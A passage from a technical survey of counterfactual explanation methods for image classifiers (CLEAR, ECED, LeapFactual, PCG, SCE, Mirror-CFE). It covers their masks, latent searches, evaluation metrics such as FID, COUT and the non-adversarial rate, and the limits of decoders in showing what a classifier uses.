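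Across five tasks on faces and ImageNet photographs, CLEAR kept between 83% and 89% of the opposing part. If these figures are simple averages of 1 − β, the typical angle in a conflict was only 93 to 95 degrees, so the classifier's push was almost perpendicular to the flow. On the smile task, however, keeping all of the opposing part raised FID from 2.18 to 4.47, and removing all of it raised FID to 3.66 and lowered the flip rate from 99.6% to 95.6%. The average correction seems too small to explain these differences, so a few steps with strong conflicts may account for most of the effect.

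The masks come from Grad-CAM, which locates the parts of an image that support a class. Grad-CAM weights each feature map in a late layer of the classifier by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, then adds up the weighted maps. For smiles, CLEAR keeps the 5% of pixels with the highest Grad-CAM values for the target class, selects the largest connected region among them, and widens it slightly. It then shrinks the mask to the size of the code's grid.

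The flow model gets no information about the target class, so the push towards a smile comes only from the classifier. But adding and removing noise can change the face inside the mask even without this push. To measure how much of the score change comes from the search, one should compare the result with a run without the push, just as the previous section used the plain reconstruction as a baseline.

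### Fine-tuning the decoder for each image

ECED, the method in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, also uses a mask but preserves the background differently. Before the search, it adjusts the decoder's weights and the background part of the code for 500 steps so that the decoder reproduces the photograph's background. It then repeatedly adds a little noise, removes it with Stable Diffusion, scores the picture, and changes only the part of the code inside the mask. The background ends up close to the original but not identical. Each photograph gets its own decoder, so two explanations can differ partly because their decoders differ.

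ECED uses a fixed mask that marks the region supporting the original class rather than the target class. A smaller mask concentrates the changes but can leave too little room to flip the prediction. In a test on 100 images, raising the mask threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered the flip rate from 100% to 95%.

In ECED, Stable Diffusion also receives a text prompt, such as "A photo of a smiling face". Only 5 of 50 noise steps are applied, which limits how much the prompt can change the image. Still, some of the smile may come from the prompt, and that part would appear regardless of which features the classifier uses.

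### Flow matching without classifier gradients

*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that Sevellec and colleagues could test only on digits. It trains a flow model on VAE codes and gives it the class that the classifier assigned to each training image. To change a 9 into a 7, the program runs the flow backwards with the label "9", then forwards with the label "7". Because the label "9" already supplies the digit's identity, the noise produced by the backward run mainly encodes style, such as slant and thickness. A full round trip would replace everything related to the class, so LeapFactual takes many partial trips and stops when the classifier's answer changes.

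This needs only the classifier's labels, so it works even when the classifier is a black box or the labels come from human annotators. Cao and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, as a stand-in for human judgement to label generated faces as smiling or not. In this test they edited the codes of an image generator instead of a VAE. The target label was reached for 70.6% of the faces after five partial trips and 99.3% after twenty.

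On handwritten digits, 98.7% of LeapFactual's images got the target label, compared with 82.8% for a gradient search that used the same VAE. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to vanishing gradients, which stopped many searches early. A better loss might have helped some of those searches, so the comparison doesn't show that a flow is always necessary.

Without gradients, the changes to the image also depend less on the classifier. The program uses the classifier's outputs to label the training images and to determine when to stop, but the flow determines which features change along the way, including some that may not affect the classifier's output. Because the flow is trained on one classifier's labels, explaining another classifier properly requires training another flow.

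### Results and speed on smiling faces

CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, is the usual test for these methods, and the most common task is to add or remove a smile. The strongest rivals to the latent methods run diffusion directly on pixels. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) restricts each denoising step to the regions where the classifier's gradient is largest. RCSB, another pixel-space method, edits within a fixed region. The table shows the results that *CLEAR* reports for 256-by-256-pixel faces. Lower is better for FID and sFID, and higher is better for COUT.

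| Method | Runs on | FID | sFID | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | codes | 2.18 | 17.4 | 0.65 | 99.6% |
| MaskDiME | pixels | 2.51 | 18.1 | 0.69 | 99.4% |
| RCSB | pixels | 3.04 | 20.0 | 0.83 | 98.9% |
| ECED | codes | 7.56 | 24.9 | 0.84 | not given |
| LDCE | codes | 13.6 | 25.8 | 0.34 | not given |
| DiME | pixels | 18.1 | 27.7 | 0.65 | 97.0% |

CLEAR has the best FID, sFID and flip rate, although its lead over MaskDiME is small. The table's comparison with ECED is not entirely fair, because CLEAR's figures are for a DenseNet-121 classifier, while ECED's are for VGG-16 and for images resized to 512 by 512 pixels. LDCE's generator had no special training on faces, which probably worsened its FID.

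On the same graphics processor, CLEAR was 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58.1 times as fast as DiME. Each step of its flow takes less computation because it works on 4,096 latent numbers instead of 196,608 pixel values, but CLEAR also takes fewer steps, 20 compared with MaskDiME's 60. When CLEAR used 40 steps, FID rose to 3.66 and the flip rate stayed about the same, so the extra steps didn't help. With 10 steps, the flip rate fell to 90.1%.

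Speeds from different papers are hard to compare. ECED takes about 150 seconds per image on an A100 processor, and its paper gives 184 seconds for ACE, a pixel-space method. Farid and colleagues had already measured exactly the same time for ACE on a different processor, an RTX 3090. If ECED's paper took the figure from them, ECED's apparent advantage may be due to the hardware. In Farid and colleagues' test, LDCE took 156 seconds for four images, or 39 seconds each.

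### What FID, flip rate and COUT measure

FID is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which Pohland and Tomlin also used. Here it compares the set of counterfactuals with the set of original photographs. A network trained to recognize objects converts every image into a list of features. For each set, the calculation takes the average μ of these lists and their covariance Σ, which records how the features vary together:

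FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

CLEAR's last step copies more than 90% of each face from the original photograph. Copying lowers FID, which would be zero for a method that returned every photograph unchanged. Without this step, CLEAR's FID was 3.52 instead of 2.18, with the same flip rate of 99.6%. The improvement is partly real, since copying removes the VAE's reconstruction errors, but it doesn't show whether the change inside the mask is realistic or explains the classifier's decision.

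The variant sFID reduces this bias. It compares counterfactuals made from a random half of the photographs with the originals in the other half, so no counterfactual is compared with its own source image. ECED's FID is 3.5 times as high as CLEAR's, but its sFID is only 1.4 times as high. Part of this narrowing occurs because two sets of different real faces also differ somewhat, which adds to every method's sFID and pushes the ratios towards 1.

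Images can become less realistic when a method reaches a high flip rate. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), a latent-diffusion method used for comparison had an sFID above 24 when pushed to a flip rate of 100%, and gave some people glowing teeth.

Even a method that does well on both measures may not be faithful. An editing program could draw a convincing smile on any face without using the classifier at all. Its images would have a low FID and would change the output of nearly every accurate smile classifier. But it would produce the same image for a classifier that relies on the mouth as for one that relies on the cheeks, so the image couldn't explain either. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that an ugly image that correctly shows the features a classifier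 uses is worth more than a beautiful one that doesn't.

COUT depends more directly on the classifier. Computing it involves ranking the pixels by how much they changed and copying them from the counterfactual into the original in groups, most changed first. After each group, the classifier scores the partly changed image. COUT is the average probability of the target class during this process minus the average probability of the original class, so it lies between −1 and 1. With two classes, CLEAR's COUT of 0.65 means the target class had an average probability of about 0.83, and ECED's 0.84 means about 0.92.

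A high COUT means that the most visible changes quickly alter the classifier's prediction, but those changes may not be meaningful. When Guo and colleagues removed the masks from MaskDiME and kept the strong classifier guidance, COUT rose from 0.87 to 0.96 on a set of smaller face images, but visible artifacts appeared and FID rose from 0.71 to 15.94. COUT also rises when a search goes well past the decision boundary. ECED continues after the prediction has flipped, which may explain part of its high score.

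### What a Grad-CAM mask may hide

CLEAR guarantees that nothing outside the final mask changes. This makes the explanation easy to read, but it also hides anything the classifier uses outside the mask. Suppose a smile classifier relies mostly on the mouth and partly on warm lighting, because photographers used warm light for the cheerful portraits in the training set. If the mask covers the mouth, the search changes the mouth until the classifier's answer flips and leaves the lighting unchanged. A reader could reasonably but wrongly conclude that lighting doesn't matter. *CLEAR* acknowledges that exact preservation outside the mask doesn't show that the mask is in the right place.

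Keeping only the largest connected region can hide features too. If the classifier responds to both the mouth and the wrinkles around the eyes, the mask may include only the mouth. Grad-CAM is also coarse, since DenseNet-121's last feature maps are only 8 by 8 for an image of this size.

People also choose the size of the mask. CLEAR uses 5% of the pixels for smiles, 12% for age and 30% for ImageNet, and no other setting differs between tasks. These values suit the features a person would expect the classifier to use, but a classifier that relies on a shortcut may use something much larger or somewhere else. With a 3% mask, the flip rate for smiles fell to 88.0%. The failures could mean that the classifier also needs evidence from outside the mask, or only that 3% of the picture is too small an area for a convincing smile. Repeating the search with a much larger mask, or with none, would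 show whether other parts of the image start to change.

### When a plain autoencoder is enough

A plain autoencoder is still a good choice for small or closely aligned images, such as digits and some medical scans, if the classifier's predictions stay the same on its reconstructions and the search produces clear rather than spotty changes. It may even be better in specialised fields. Farid and colleagues warn that general-purpose diffusion models may do poorly on biomedical images, and a modest autoencoder trained on the right kind of scan can be easier to obtain than a good diffusion model for the same scans.

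The result of a plain latent search is also easier to interpret, because it depends only on the classifier, the autoencoder and the search settings. A method like CLEAR adds a flow model, random noise and a mask, any of which can affect what changes in the picture. The gain in realism is usually worth the added complexity for a face or a street scene, but a small autoencoder can turn a 4 into a 9 by closing the gap at the top without these additions.

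## Misleading changes that the search still finds

A latent search can mislead even with a good decoder and sensible settings. Sometimes the code moves into a region where the decoder had no training examples, and the picture is distorted. Other times the picture stays realistic, but a trivial detail changes the classifier's output. Methods that prevent distortion often don't prevent these trivial changes.

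### Distorted images

The basic update does not depend on where the training codes lie. In an invented example, the raw score rises by 0.2 for each unit of slant and by 1 for each unit of loop size, and the training digits go up to 10 units of slant but only 2 of loop size. If the score must rise by 4, the search could stay within the training range by adding 10 units of slant and 2 of loop size. Gradient steps instead add about 0.8 units of slant and 3.8 of loop size, which makes the loop almost twice as large as any the decoder was trained on.

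The decoder has to extrapolate beyond the training range. The classifier was probably never trained on such images either, so its score may keep rising as the picture gets worse. Zaher and colleagues show several examples from plain latent searches, including a face stretched unnaturally long with distortions under the chin, and a leaf with a pointed bump that no real leaf would have.

Readers can usually spot distortion in a face but may miss it in a tissue slide. A simple check is to measure the distance from the final code to the nearest training code and compare it with the same distance for ordinary images the autoencoder didn't see in training.

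### Trivial changes in realistic images

In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, the decoder's realistic images of pullovers without collars fooled the classifier. In detailed photographs, the change can be much harder to see. The final image looks almost the same as the reconstruction, perhaps with slightly different shading, yet the classifier now calls the cat a dog. A reader who expects an explanation may wrongly conclude that the most visible difference caused the new label.

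A more capable decoder makes such changes easier to find, because the search can spread them over more directions. Suppose the decoder can draw n perpendicular directions and the raw score changes at a rate c along each. The shortest change that adds s to the score then has length

s / (c√n)

With s = 2 and c = 0.1, the length is 2.5 for 64 directions. For 4,096 directions, the length is only 0.31, and no direction changes by more than 0.005.

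Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, search the latent space of Stable Diffusion's VAE to make adversarial images. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* lists two kinds of remedy, penalizing changes that leave the data manifold and using adversarially robust models. The penalties can prevent distortion, but they have no effect on adversarial images that lie on the manifold.

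### Keeping the code within range

The simplest way to prevent distortion is to limit each latent number to the range it takes on real images. After every step, the program applies

zₖ ← min(max(zₖ, aₖ), bₖ)

where aₖ and bₖ are the smallest and largest values of that number over a set of real images. The 2026 method by Bender and colleagues uses the same kind of limit, measured on validation images, although it moves one component straight to its limit instead of searching step by step. One unusual image can make the range too wide, so the 1st and 99th percentiles may be safer than the extremes.

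These limits don't guarantee a realistic image, as Bender and colleagues acknowledge, because they ignore how the latent numbers vary together. Imagine two latent numbers with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The codes (2, 2) and (2, −2) both pass the separate limits if each number may go up to 2 in either direction, but hardly any real image has a code like (2, −2). A limit on the Mahalanobis distance catches this:

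√((z − m)ᵀS⁻¹(z − m)) ≤ r

Here m is the mean and S is the covariance matrix of the training codes. The distance is 2.1 for (2, 2) and 8.9 for (2, −2). One can set r so that 99% of the training codes pass.

Even this limit only surrounds the data with an ellipsoid, which may contain gaps in the data. To avoid them, the search needs an estimate of how reliable the decoder is at each code.

### Steps that account for curvature and uncertainty

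Pegios and colleagues build this information into the step itself. Their decoder returns an average image μ(z) and an uncertainty σ(z) for each value in it. Both have Jacobians, J_μ and J_σ, and the method combines them into a matrix:

M(z) = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ

The search then repeats

z ← z − η · r/‖r‖, where r = M(z)⁻¹∇ℓ

and ℓ is the classification loss. This is a Riemannian step, meaning that the measure of distance can differ from place to place. The J_μ part accounts for how strongly the decoder stretches each direction, which changes along a curved manifold. The J_σ part makes a move expensive if the uncertainty rises steeply along it.

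For example, suppose the loss falls equally fast along two latent directions, and the average image changes at a rate of 1 along each. The uncertainty also rises at a rate of 3 along one of them. The entries of M are then 1 and 1 + 3² = 10, so the step moves ten times as far in the safe direction as in the uncertain one. Dividing by ‖r‖ fixes the length of every step, so tiny gradients don't stall the search.

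With plain latent steps, rescaling a latent number changes the path. Using M prevents this when the steps are small, because M accounts for the decoder's scaling.

On the census records, the Riemannian search needed twice as many steps as the plain latent search to reach a similar flip rate, but its results stayed closer to the data. They were on average 0.06 from the nearest training record, compared with 0.20 for the plain search.

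Pegios and colleagues tested the method only on tabular data and a small artificial surface, and their VAE for the census records had five latent dimensions. The method depends on accurate uncertainty estimates, and they note that existing ways to get these work only in low-dimensional spaces. It also does little to prevent trivial changes, because M measures distance by how much the decoder's output changes. A detail that alters the pixels only slightly therefore counts as a small move, even if the classifier responds strongly to it.

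The second version, RSGD-C, measures distance by how much the activations in the classifier's last hidden layer change. This makes the path depend more on the classifier, but an ordinary classifier's features have the same weaknesses as its predictions.

### Measuring the path with a robust model

Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), which Zaher and colleagues published in January 2026, takes its features from a different network, a robust model whose training included adversarial images. Such a model's features tend to change little when someone adds faint noise to a picture and more when the visible content changes. A geodesic is a shortest path under a chosen measure of distance.

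PCG adjusts a whole path of codes, from z₀ to z_T, usually with T = 10. The path begins at the original image's code and ends, at first, at the code of a real image from the target class. Its cost, called the energy, is

E = (T/2) Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ ‖hₖ(g(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(g(zᵢ))‖²

where hₖ is the output of the robust model's layer k, and wₖ is 1 divided by the number of values in that layer. Squaring the differences makes one large jump cost more than several small ones covering the same distance, so a low-energy path changes the picture gradually.

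The search has two phases:

1. For 200 steps, keep both ends fixed and adjust the codes between them to lower E.
2. For another 300 steps, let the far end move as well, and lower E + λ·ℓ(f(g(z_T)), y′). The weight λ starts at 0.0001 and grows fivefold every 50 steps.

Every 50 steps in the second phase, the program also checks the path for images that f already assigns to the target class. It ends the path at the one closest to the original, then adds codes to restore the path's length. PCG therefore approaches the decision boundary from the target class, while the searches described so far start from the original.

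Zaher and colleagues tested PCG on AFHQ (cats, dogs and wild animals), FFHQ (human faces) and PlantVillage (healthy and diseased leaves). They produced the images with StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, two high-quality image generators, and used separately trained encoders. The main classifiers were ordinary VGG-19 networks with two classes each.

All four baselines search latent codes. REVISE is Joshi and colleagues' method with a pixel-distance penalty, VSGD takes plain steps in latent space, as Dombrowski and colleagues do, and RSGD and RSGD-C are Pegios and colleagues' two methods. The table gives the results for AFHQ with StyleGAN2.

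| Method | FID | R-FID | R-LPIPS | Semantic margin | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 18.5 | 50.1 | 0.67 | −0.48 | 98% |
| VSGD | 23.5 | 46.7 | 0.79 | −0.14 | 92% |
| RSGD | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 96% |
| RSGD-C | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 94% |
| PCG | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 95% |

R-FID and R-LPIPS are versions of FID and LPIPS that use a robust network's features, and lower values are better. The semantic margin is the average distance from the counterfactual to its 16 nearest training images outside the target class, minus the average distance to its 16 nearest in the target class. A positive margin means the counterfactual resembles the target class more than other classes, as measured by a robust Inception-V3 network.

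The flip rates are too similar to reveal the problem. REVISE flips the most decisions but has the lowest margin, which suggests that many of its "dogs" still look like cats. Its R-FID is also nearly three times its FID, while PCG's two scores are almost equal.

PCG also did best on the other datasets when Zaher and colleagues measured distance with the robust Inception-V3. Its images were 0.20 to 0.31 from the originals, compared with 1.75 to 2.11 for the best baseline on each dataset. However, REVISE's images were closer in straight-line pixel distance on all three datasets. An adversarial image can be very close in pixels, so a smaller pixel distance isn't necessarily an advantage.

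The comparison puts RSGD at a disadvantage. Zaher and colleagues used a version without the uncertainty term because their generators don't estimate uncertainty, so the results don't show how well Pegios and colleagues' full method would work on images.

The classifier also causes part of the problem. When Zaher and colleagues explained a robust classifier instead of an ordinary one, the R-FID of plain latent steps improved from 39.7 to 16.6. PCG reached 9.4 with an ordinary classifier of the same architecture. PCG took 3.4 minutes per image on an H100 GPU, about twice as long as plain latent steps.

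### How the robust model affects the explanation

The robust model also affects the explanation. Suppose f responds equally to ear shape and fur colour, but changing the ears takes four times as much energy as an equally large change to the fur. The lowest-energy way to reach a given score then changes the fur four times as much as the ears. A robust model with different features could reverse these proportions, even if f stayed the same.

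The formula also gives a reason to doubt Zaher and colleagues' explanation of why PCG works. They argue that their measure of distance gives adversarial directions high energy. But a change that the robust model barely responds to adds almost nothing to the energy E. If such a change flipped f, the resulting image would be adversarial and still have both low energy and low classification loss.

PCG may avoid such images because of where it starts. It begins with a real dog, which already has dog-like features, and moves towards the cat for a fixed number of steps. All the baselines started from the original image, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the robust features from the benefit of starting in the target class.

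An experiment with the weight λ is consistent with this concern. When Zaher and colleagues kept λ at 0.0001 throughout, only 37% of the final images stayed in the target class. Among images that stayed in the target class under every setting, the average LPIPS distance from the originals was 0.05 with the constant weight, compared with 0.21 with the usual schedule. Such small changes could be adversarial, or the originals could have been close to the decision boundary.

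The robust features seem to matter. R-FID was 12.2 with only the early layers of the robust ResNet-50 and 7.1 with the early and late layers together. Both are far below the best baseline's 28.3, though, so something else must account for much of the improvement.

The choice of target image has a limited effect on the result. Zaher and colleagues ran the cat-to-dog search from 15 different dogs for each cat. The resulting images differed from each other only 21% as much as random pairs of dogs do, so PCG wasn't simply copying the dog it started from.

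The evaluation also favours robust features. R-FID, R-LPIPS and the semantic margin all use robust networks, which probably respond to many of the same features as the network that guides the search. These metrics give good evidence that the pictures resemble the target class, but not that the change shows what f relies on. The robust ResNet-50 was also trained on ImageNet photographs, and Zaher and colleagues warn that its distances may become less meaningful on very different images, which would include X-rays.

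### Searching on a smoothed copy of the classifier

The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE; Bender et al., 2025) changes the gradient instead of the distance. An image classifier's score can have many small bumps, even among realistic images. A search that follows the exact gradient may climb one of these bumps and flip the classification without changing anything that usually affects the classifier's output.

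For example, let a measure ear shape and b a faint fur texture, with the raw score

s = a + 0.5·sin(20b) − 0.5

The picture starts at a = b = 0, and the classifier's answer changes when s reaches zero. The gradient at the start is (1, 10), so the search mostly changes the texture. With small steps, it reaches the boundary at about a = 0.01 and b = 0.07. Averaging the gradient over a wide enough range of b removes the sine term and leaves (1, 0), so the search changes only the ears and reaches the boundary at a = 0.5.

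In general, smoothing replaces the gradient ∇f with a weighted average over nearby images. Averaging over every image's neighbourhood would take too long, so SCE follows the gradient of a smoothed copy of the classifier, f̂. *SCE-LITE-HQ*, which adapts SCE to latent codes, gives the copy's training loss as

KL(f̂(x) ‖ f(x)) + λ₁L_MixUp + λ₂L_LS + λ₃L_Adv

The first term makes the copy agree with f. MixUp trains the copy on blends of two images, which encourages its score to change steadily from one image to the other. Label smoothing (LS) discourages extreme confidence, and the last term trains the copy on adversarial images. The copy also uses smoother activation functions.

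SCE stops only when the original classifier changes its answer. To check the result, Bender and colleagues train another copy from a different random starting point and compute the non-adversarial rate:

non-adversarial rate = flips that also occur in the new copy / all flips of f

The experiments compared SCE with ACE, DiME and FastDiME, a faster variant of DiME. All four are diffusion methods that edit pixels, so the results don't directly show how much an autoencoder search would benefit from smoothing.

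One test used celebrity faces with a mark like a copyright tag in the corner. The tag appeared more often on smiling faces, so a smile classifier could learn to rely on it. The last column of the table is the product of the other two, the share of all attempts that flipped both the ResNet-18 classifier and its copy.

| Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Flipped both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19% |
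| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 9% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 94% |

DiME's flip rate was close to SCE's, but nearly all of DiME's flips depended on details specific to the original classifier. SCE's advantage was smaller with a vision transformer, a different type of network. SCE had a flip rate of 66.5% and a non-adversarial rate of 63.9%, so 42% of its attempts flipped both models, compared with 32% for ACE.

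On smiling faces without the tag, ACE did better than SCE. Its flip rate was 99%, compared with 81% for SCE, and its non-adversarial rate was 98%, compared with 92.6%. Smoothing therefore isn't always necessary.

Bender and colleagues also tested SCE on an artificial dataset called Square, removing one part of the method at a time. Each image shows a square on a plain background, and only the square's position, its brightness and the background's brightness vary. The full method flipped the classifier's prediction for every image, with a non-adversarial rate of 96.1%. Without the generative model, the flip rate fell to 48.5% and the non-adversarial rate to 41.4%, so the smoothed copy alone didn't prevent adversarial changes.

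Without smoothing, the search flipped only 2% of the images. Half of those flips carried over to the copy, but there were too few flips for that figure to be reliable. Smoothing helped here mainly by letting the search make progress at all. Without it, the exact gradient probably led the search to flat regions or small bumps. A method can also have a high non-adversarial rate while rarely flipping an image. On the same dataset, ACE scored 100% but flipped only 3.4% of the images.

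### What a transferred flip proves

If a change that flips one model's prediction also flips the other's, it affects something the two models have in common. Both were trained on similar images and make similar predictions, so what they share is more likely to be a general pattern than an accident of one network's weights.

The shared pattern may still be meaningless to a person. Separately trained networks can respond to the same faint texture, particularly if they have the same architecture and training images. Bender and colleagues (2026) accept that a change without visible meaning can score well if it carries over between the models used for the test. They treat a good score as necessary but not sufficient, and give more weight to whether the images help repair a classifier.

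The rate also depends on how far past the decision boundary the search goes. Suppose the copy's raw scores differ from f's by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.5. An image with a raw score of 0.1 from f would flip the copy 58% of the time, and one with a score of 1 would flip it 98% of the time. A method can therefore raise its rate by going further past the boundary. Stopping close to the boundary probably doesn't explain DiME's 12.4%, since under this assumption even an image exactly on the boundary would flip the copy about half the time.

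The non-adversarial rate also depends on the details of the test, so small differences between published rates may not mean much. For the same hair-colour task, FastDiME's rate was 52.3% in SCE's benchmark and 62.5% in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, which used its own implementations and its own copy of the test.

A flip that fails to transfer is even harder to interpret, because the purpose was to explain f, not its copy. In the example with the ears and the fur, the texture changes f's score by up to 0.5 in either direction. Most pictures are probably further from the boundary than that, so texture rarely decides their class. But this picture started 0.5 below the boundary, and a slight change in its texture is almost enough to flip it. Discarding that result because the smoothed copy ignores texture would lose a correct explanation of f's decision on this picture.

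A transferred flip is therefore more useful for learning what a classifier generally relies on, for example when looking for a bias that affects many images. To explain one decision, it makes sense to keep the flips that didn't transfer and label them as specific to that classifier. If a hospital uses f, a patient's result depends on f's quirks, whether or not another network shares them.

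## Testing whether the image shows what the classifier uses

A latent search can only show changes that its decoder can draw, so it leaves out features like the faint scanner speckle in the first section's example. The decoder can also add changes that the classifier ignores, because when it changes one feature, it also changes others that usually occur with it in the training images. Good scores for realism and flip rate don't rule out either error.

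### The drawable share of the gradient

The pixel gradient G gives a rough measure of how much the decoder leaves out. The decoder can draw only the part of G that is a combination of the columns of its Jacobian J. The drawable share is the squared length of this part divided by the squared length of G:

drawable share = ‖PG‖² / ‖G‖², where P = J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ

To find PG, one solves an ordinary least-squares problem for the code change v that brings Jv closest to G.

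For the two-pixel classifier, G is (1, 10) and the decoder can change only the first pixel, so the share is 1/101, or about 1%. If the second pixel's weight were 0 instead of 10, the share would be 100%, and if the weight were 1,000, it would be about one in a million. The latent search's image doesn't show this difference.

For the artificial digits in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, the decoder could draw 10% of the squared gradient for the ordinary network, compared with 1% for random noise. The share rose to 46% for the adversarially trained network, which still left more than half that the decoder couldn't draw. On reconstructed CIFAR-10 photographs, with a code of 144 numbers, the share was about 7% for the gradients in the user study and would have been 5% for random noise.

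The share is meaningful only when compared with the share for noise, which is the number of latent dimensions divided by the number of pixel values. A normalizing flow can draw every image, so its share is 100% for any gradient, including pure noise. The formula also counts a direction as drawable if the decoder barely stretches it, although the search will hardly use that direction. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that the Jacobian of a perfectly trained autoencoder spans exactly the directions along the data manifold, and suggests keeping only the most strongly stretched directions when the autoencoder is imperfect. Anyone who reports a share should therefore say how many directions it includes.

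### Ordinary images and all possible inputs

Whether a low share matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Directions in which real images never vary, such as the second pixel in the example, can't explain why a classifier separates one set of real 4s from one set of real 9s. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* goes further and argues that a pattern with no meaningful relationship to the data isn't an explanation at all, even if the classifier is highly sensitive to it.

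The decoder is a problem for an engineer who needs to know how the classifier will behave with a faulty sensor, a new scanner or a deliberate attack. The images in these cases may differ from the training images in exactly the directions that the decoder removes.

*Counterfactual Training* distinguishes the two goals by calling a counterfactual plausible if it is consistent with the data and faithful if it is consistent with what the model has learned about the data. Plausibility may not be enough, even for ordinary images, because autoencoders also discard faint patterns that vary from one real image to the next. The decoder can't reproduce these patterns, and some of them may predict the class.

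### Predictive patterns that people can't see

The best evidence for such patterns comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019). They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its product with the label is above zero on average. It is robust if this average stays above zero after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every image. Useful features that fail this condition are non-robust. The shape of a bird's beak is probably robust to small pixel changes, whereas a faint texture that is more common in photographs of birds is not.

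Their experiment tests whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. They altered pictures of birds until a classifier called them bicycles, then trained networks on these pictures with the label "bicycle". A person still sees a bird in them, so only the non-robust features match the label. The table shows how accurately the trained networks classified unaltered test photographs.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
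|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random new class for each image | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same new class for every image of an old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The bottom row is the most convincing because, if every altered cat is labeled "dog", a network that learned from visible shapes would call real cats dogs and do worse than chance. In the middle row, the alterations may have added some visible evidence for the new class, although Gabriel Goh found that this could account for only a small amount of the accuracy.

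Ilyas and colleagues conclude that methods which make explanations readable by imposing a "prior", an assumption about what images should look like, hide predictive features that the model uses. They argue that as long as models rely on these features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. A decoder imposes such a prior. But they didn't measure which of these non-robust features an autoencoder keeps, and a large VAE probably keeps some. They also treat faithfulness as all or nothing. A picture of the part the decoder can draw, published with the size of that share, would show a reader something true about the classifier and how much is missing.

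Later work suggests that there are several kinds of these patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes small patterns entangled with visible features from dataset artifacts that are independent of those features. If a faint texture always accompanies a beak, a counterfactual that changes the beak at least directs the reader to the right part of the bird. An independent artifact, such as scanner speckle, can be missing from the explanation entirely. According to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), some adversarial images don't use predictive patterns at all and instead exploit blind spots in one set of weights.

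*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way natural features are. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. This doubt is reasonable, but it makes little difference here, because an explanation has to describe what the classifier uses, whether or not it would be useful in another kind of training.

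### What the decoder adds

*Feature Visualization* (2017) raised the opposite concern, that a generator adds things to the picture. The article describes a spectrum of methods for getting images that strongly activate a neuron or a class score. At one end, an unrestricted search produces adversarial noise. At the other, researchers look through real images, which contain many things that merely accompany whatever the network responds to. Searching a generator's latent space is close to the real-image end. It gives the most photorealistic results, but it may be unclear which parts of an image come from the network and which from the generator.

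For example, suppose a smile classifier uses only the mouth, and the decoder has learned from real faces that people narrow their eyes when they smile. Raising the corners of the mouth then narrows the eyes too, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the classifier uses both. If the decoder always changes the mouth and eyes by equal amounts, the drawable share is 50%, because the decoder can't change the mouth alone. A simple test is to copy the original eyes back into the counterfactual and score it again. If the score stays the same, the narrowed eyes came from the decoder.

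*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* shows that an explanation can score well on a benchmark by reflecting the data rather than the classifier. The benchmark, remove-and-retrain, deletes the pixels an explanation ranks as most important, retrains the classifier, and measures how far its accuracy falls. On the artificial digits, a ranking computed from the decoder alone did better than every explanation method tested, although it contained no information about the classifier. The paper notes that such a ranking wouldn't work on images with additional objects irrelevant to the class.

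### Decoding the classifier's own features

Since the autoencoder causes both errors, several researchers have tried to replace its code with something closer to the classifier. Mirror-CFE, which Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, introduced, uses the classifier's own last layer of features as the code, z = F(x). The score is linear in these features, so the boundary between two classes is flat. If the raw score is w·z + b, no search is necessary, because the features can move straight through the boundary:

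z_k = z − 2k · (w·z + b) / ‖w‖² · w

This multiplies the raw score by 1 − 2k. A 4 with a raw score of −2 for "9" reaches the boundary at k = 0.5 and a probability of 73% at k = 0.75. At k = 1 it reaches its mirror image, where the score has the opposite sign. (The printed formula divides by ‖w‖ only once, which is correct only if w has length 1.)

A decoder then turns the new features into an image. Chowdhury and colleagues train it so that the classifier gives the decoded image the intended probability. When they also penalized differences from the original image, the decoder learned to return almost the same image with imperceptible noise that flipped the classifier's answer. They replaced this penalty with one that keeps distances between images in proportion to distances between features. A decoder trained on the classifier's responses can thus learn to produce the noise that an ordinary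 autoencoder would remove.

The features also lacked the fine detail needed for larger images. Chowdhury and colleagues pass detail from earlier layers to the decoder through skip connections, edit that detail to match the new features, and use a mask to restrict where it changes. On celebrity faces, with the classes "mouth closed" and "mouth slightly open", unedited skip connections gave a flip rate of 3%. Editing them raised it to 78%, and adding the mask raised it to 94%. Like CLEAR's mask, this one can hide features.

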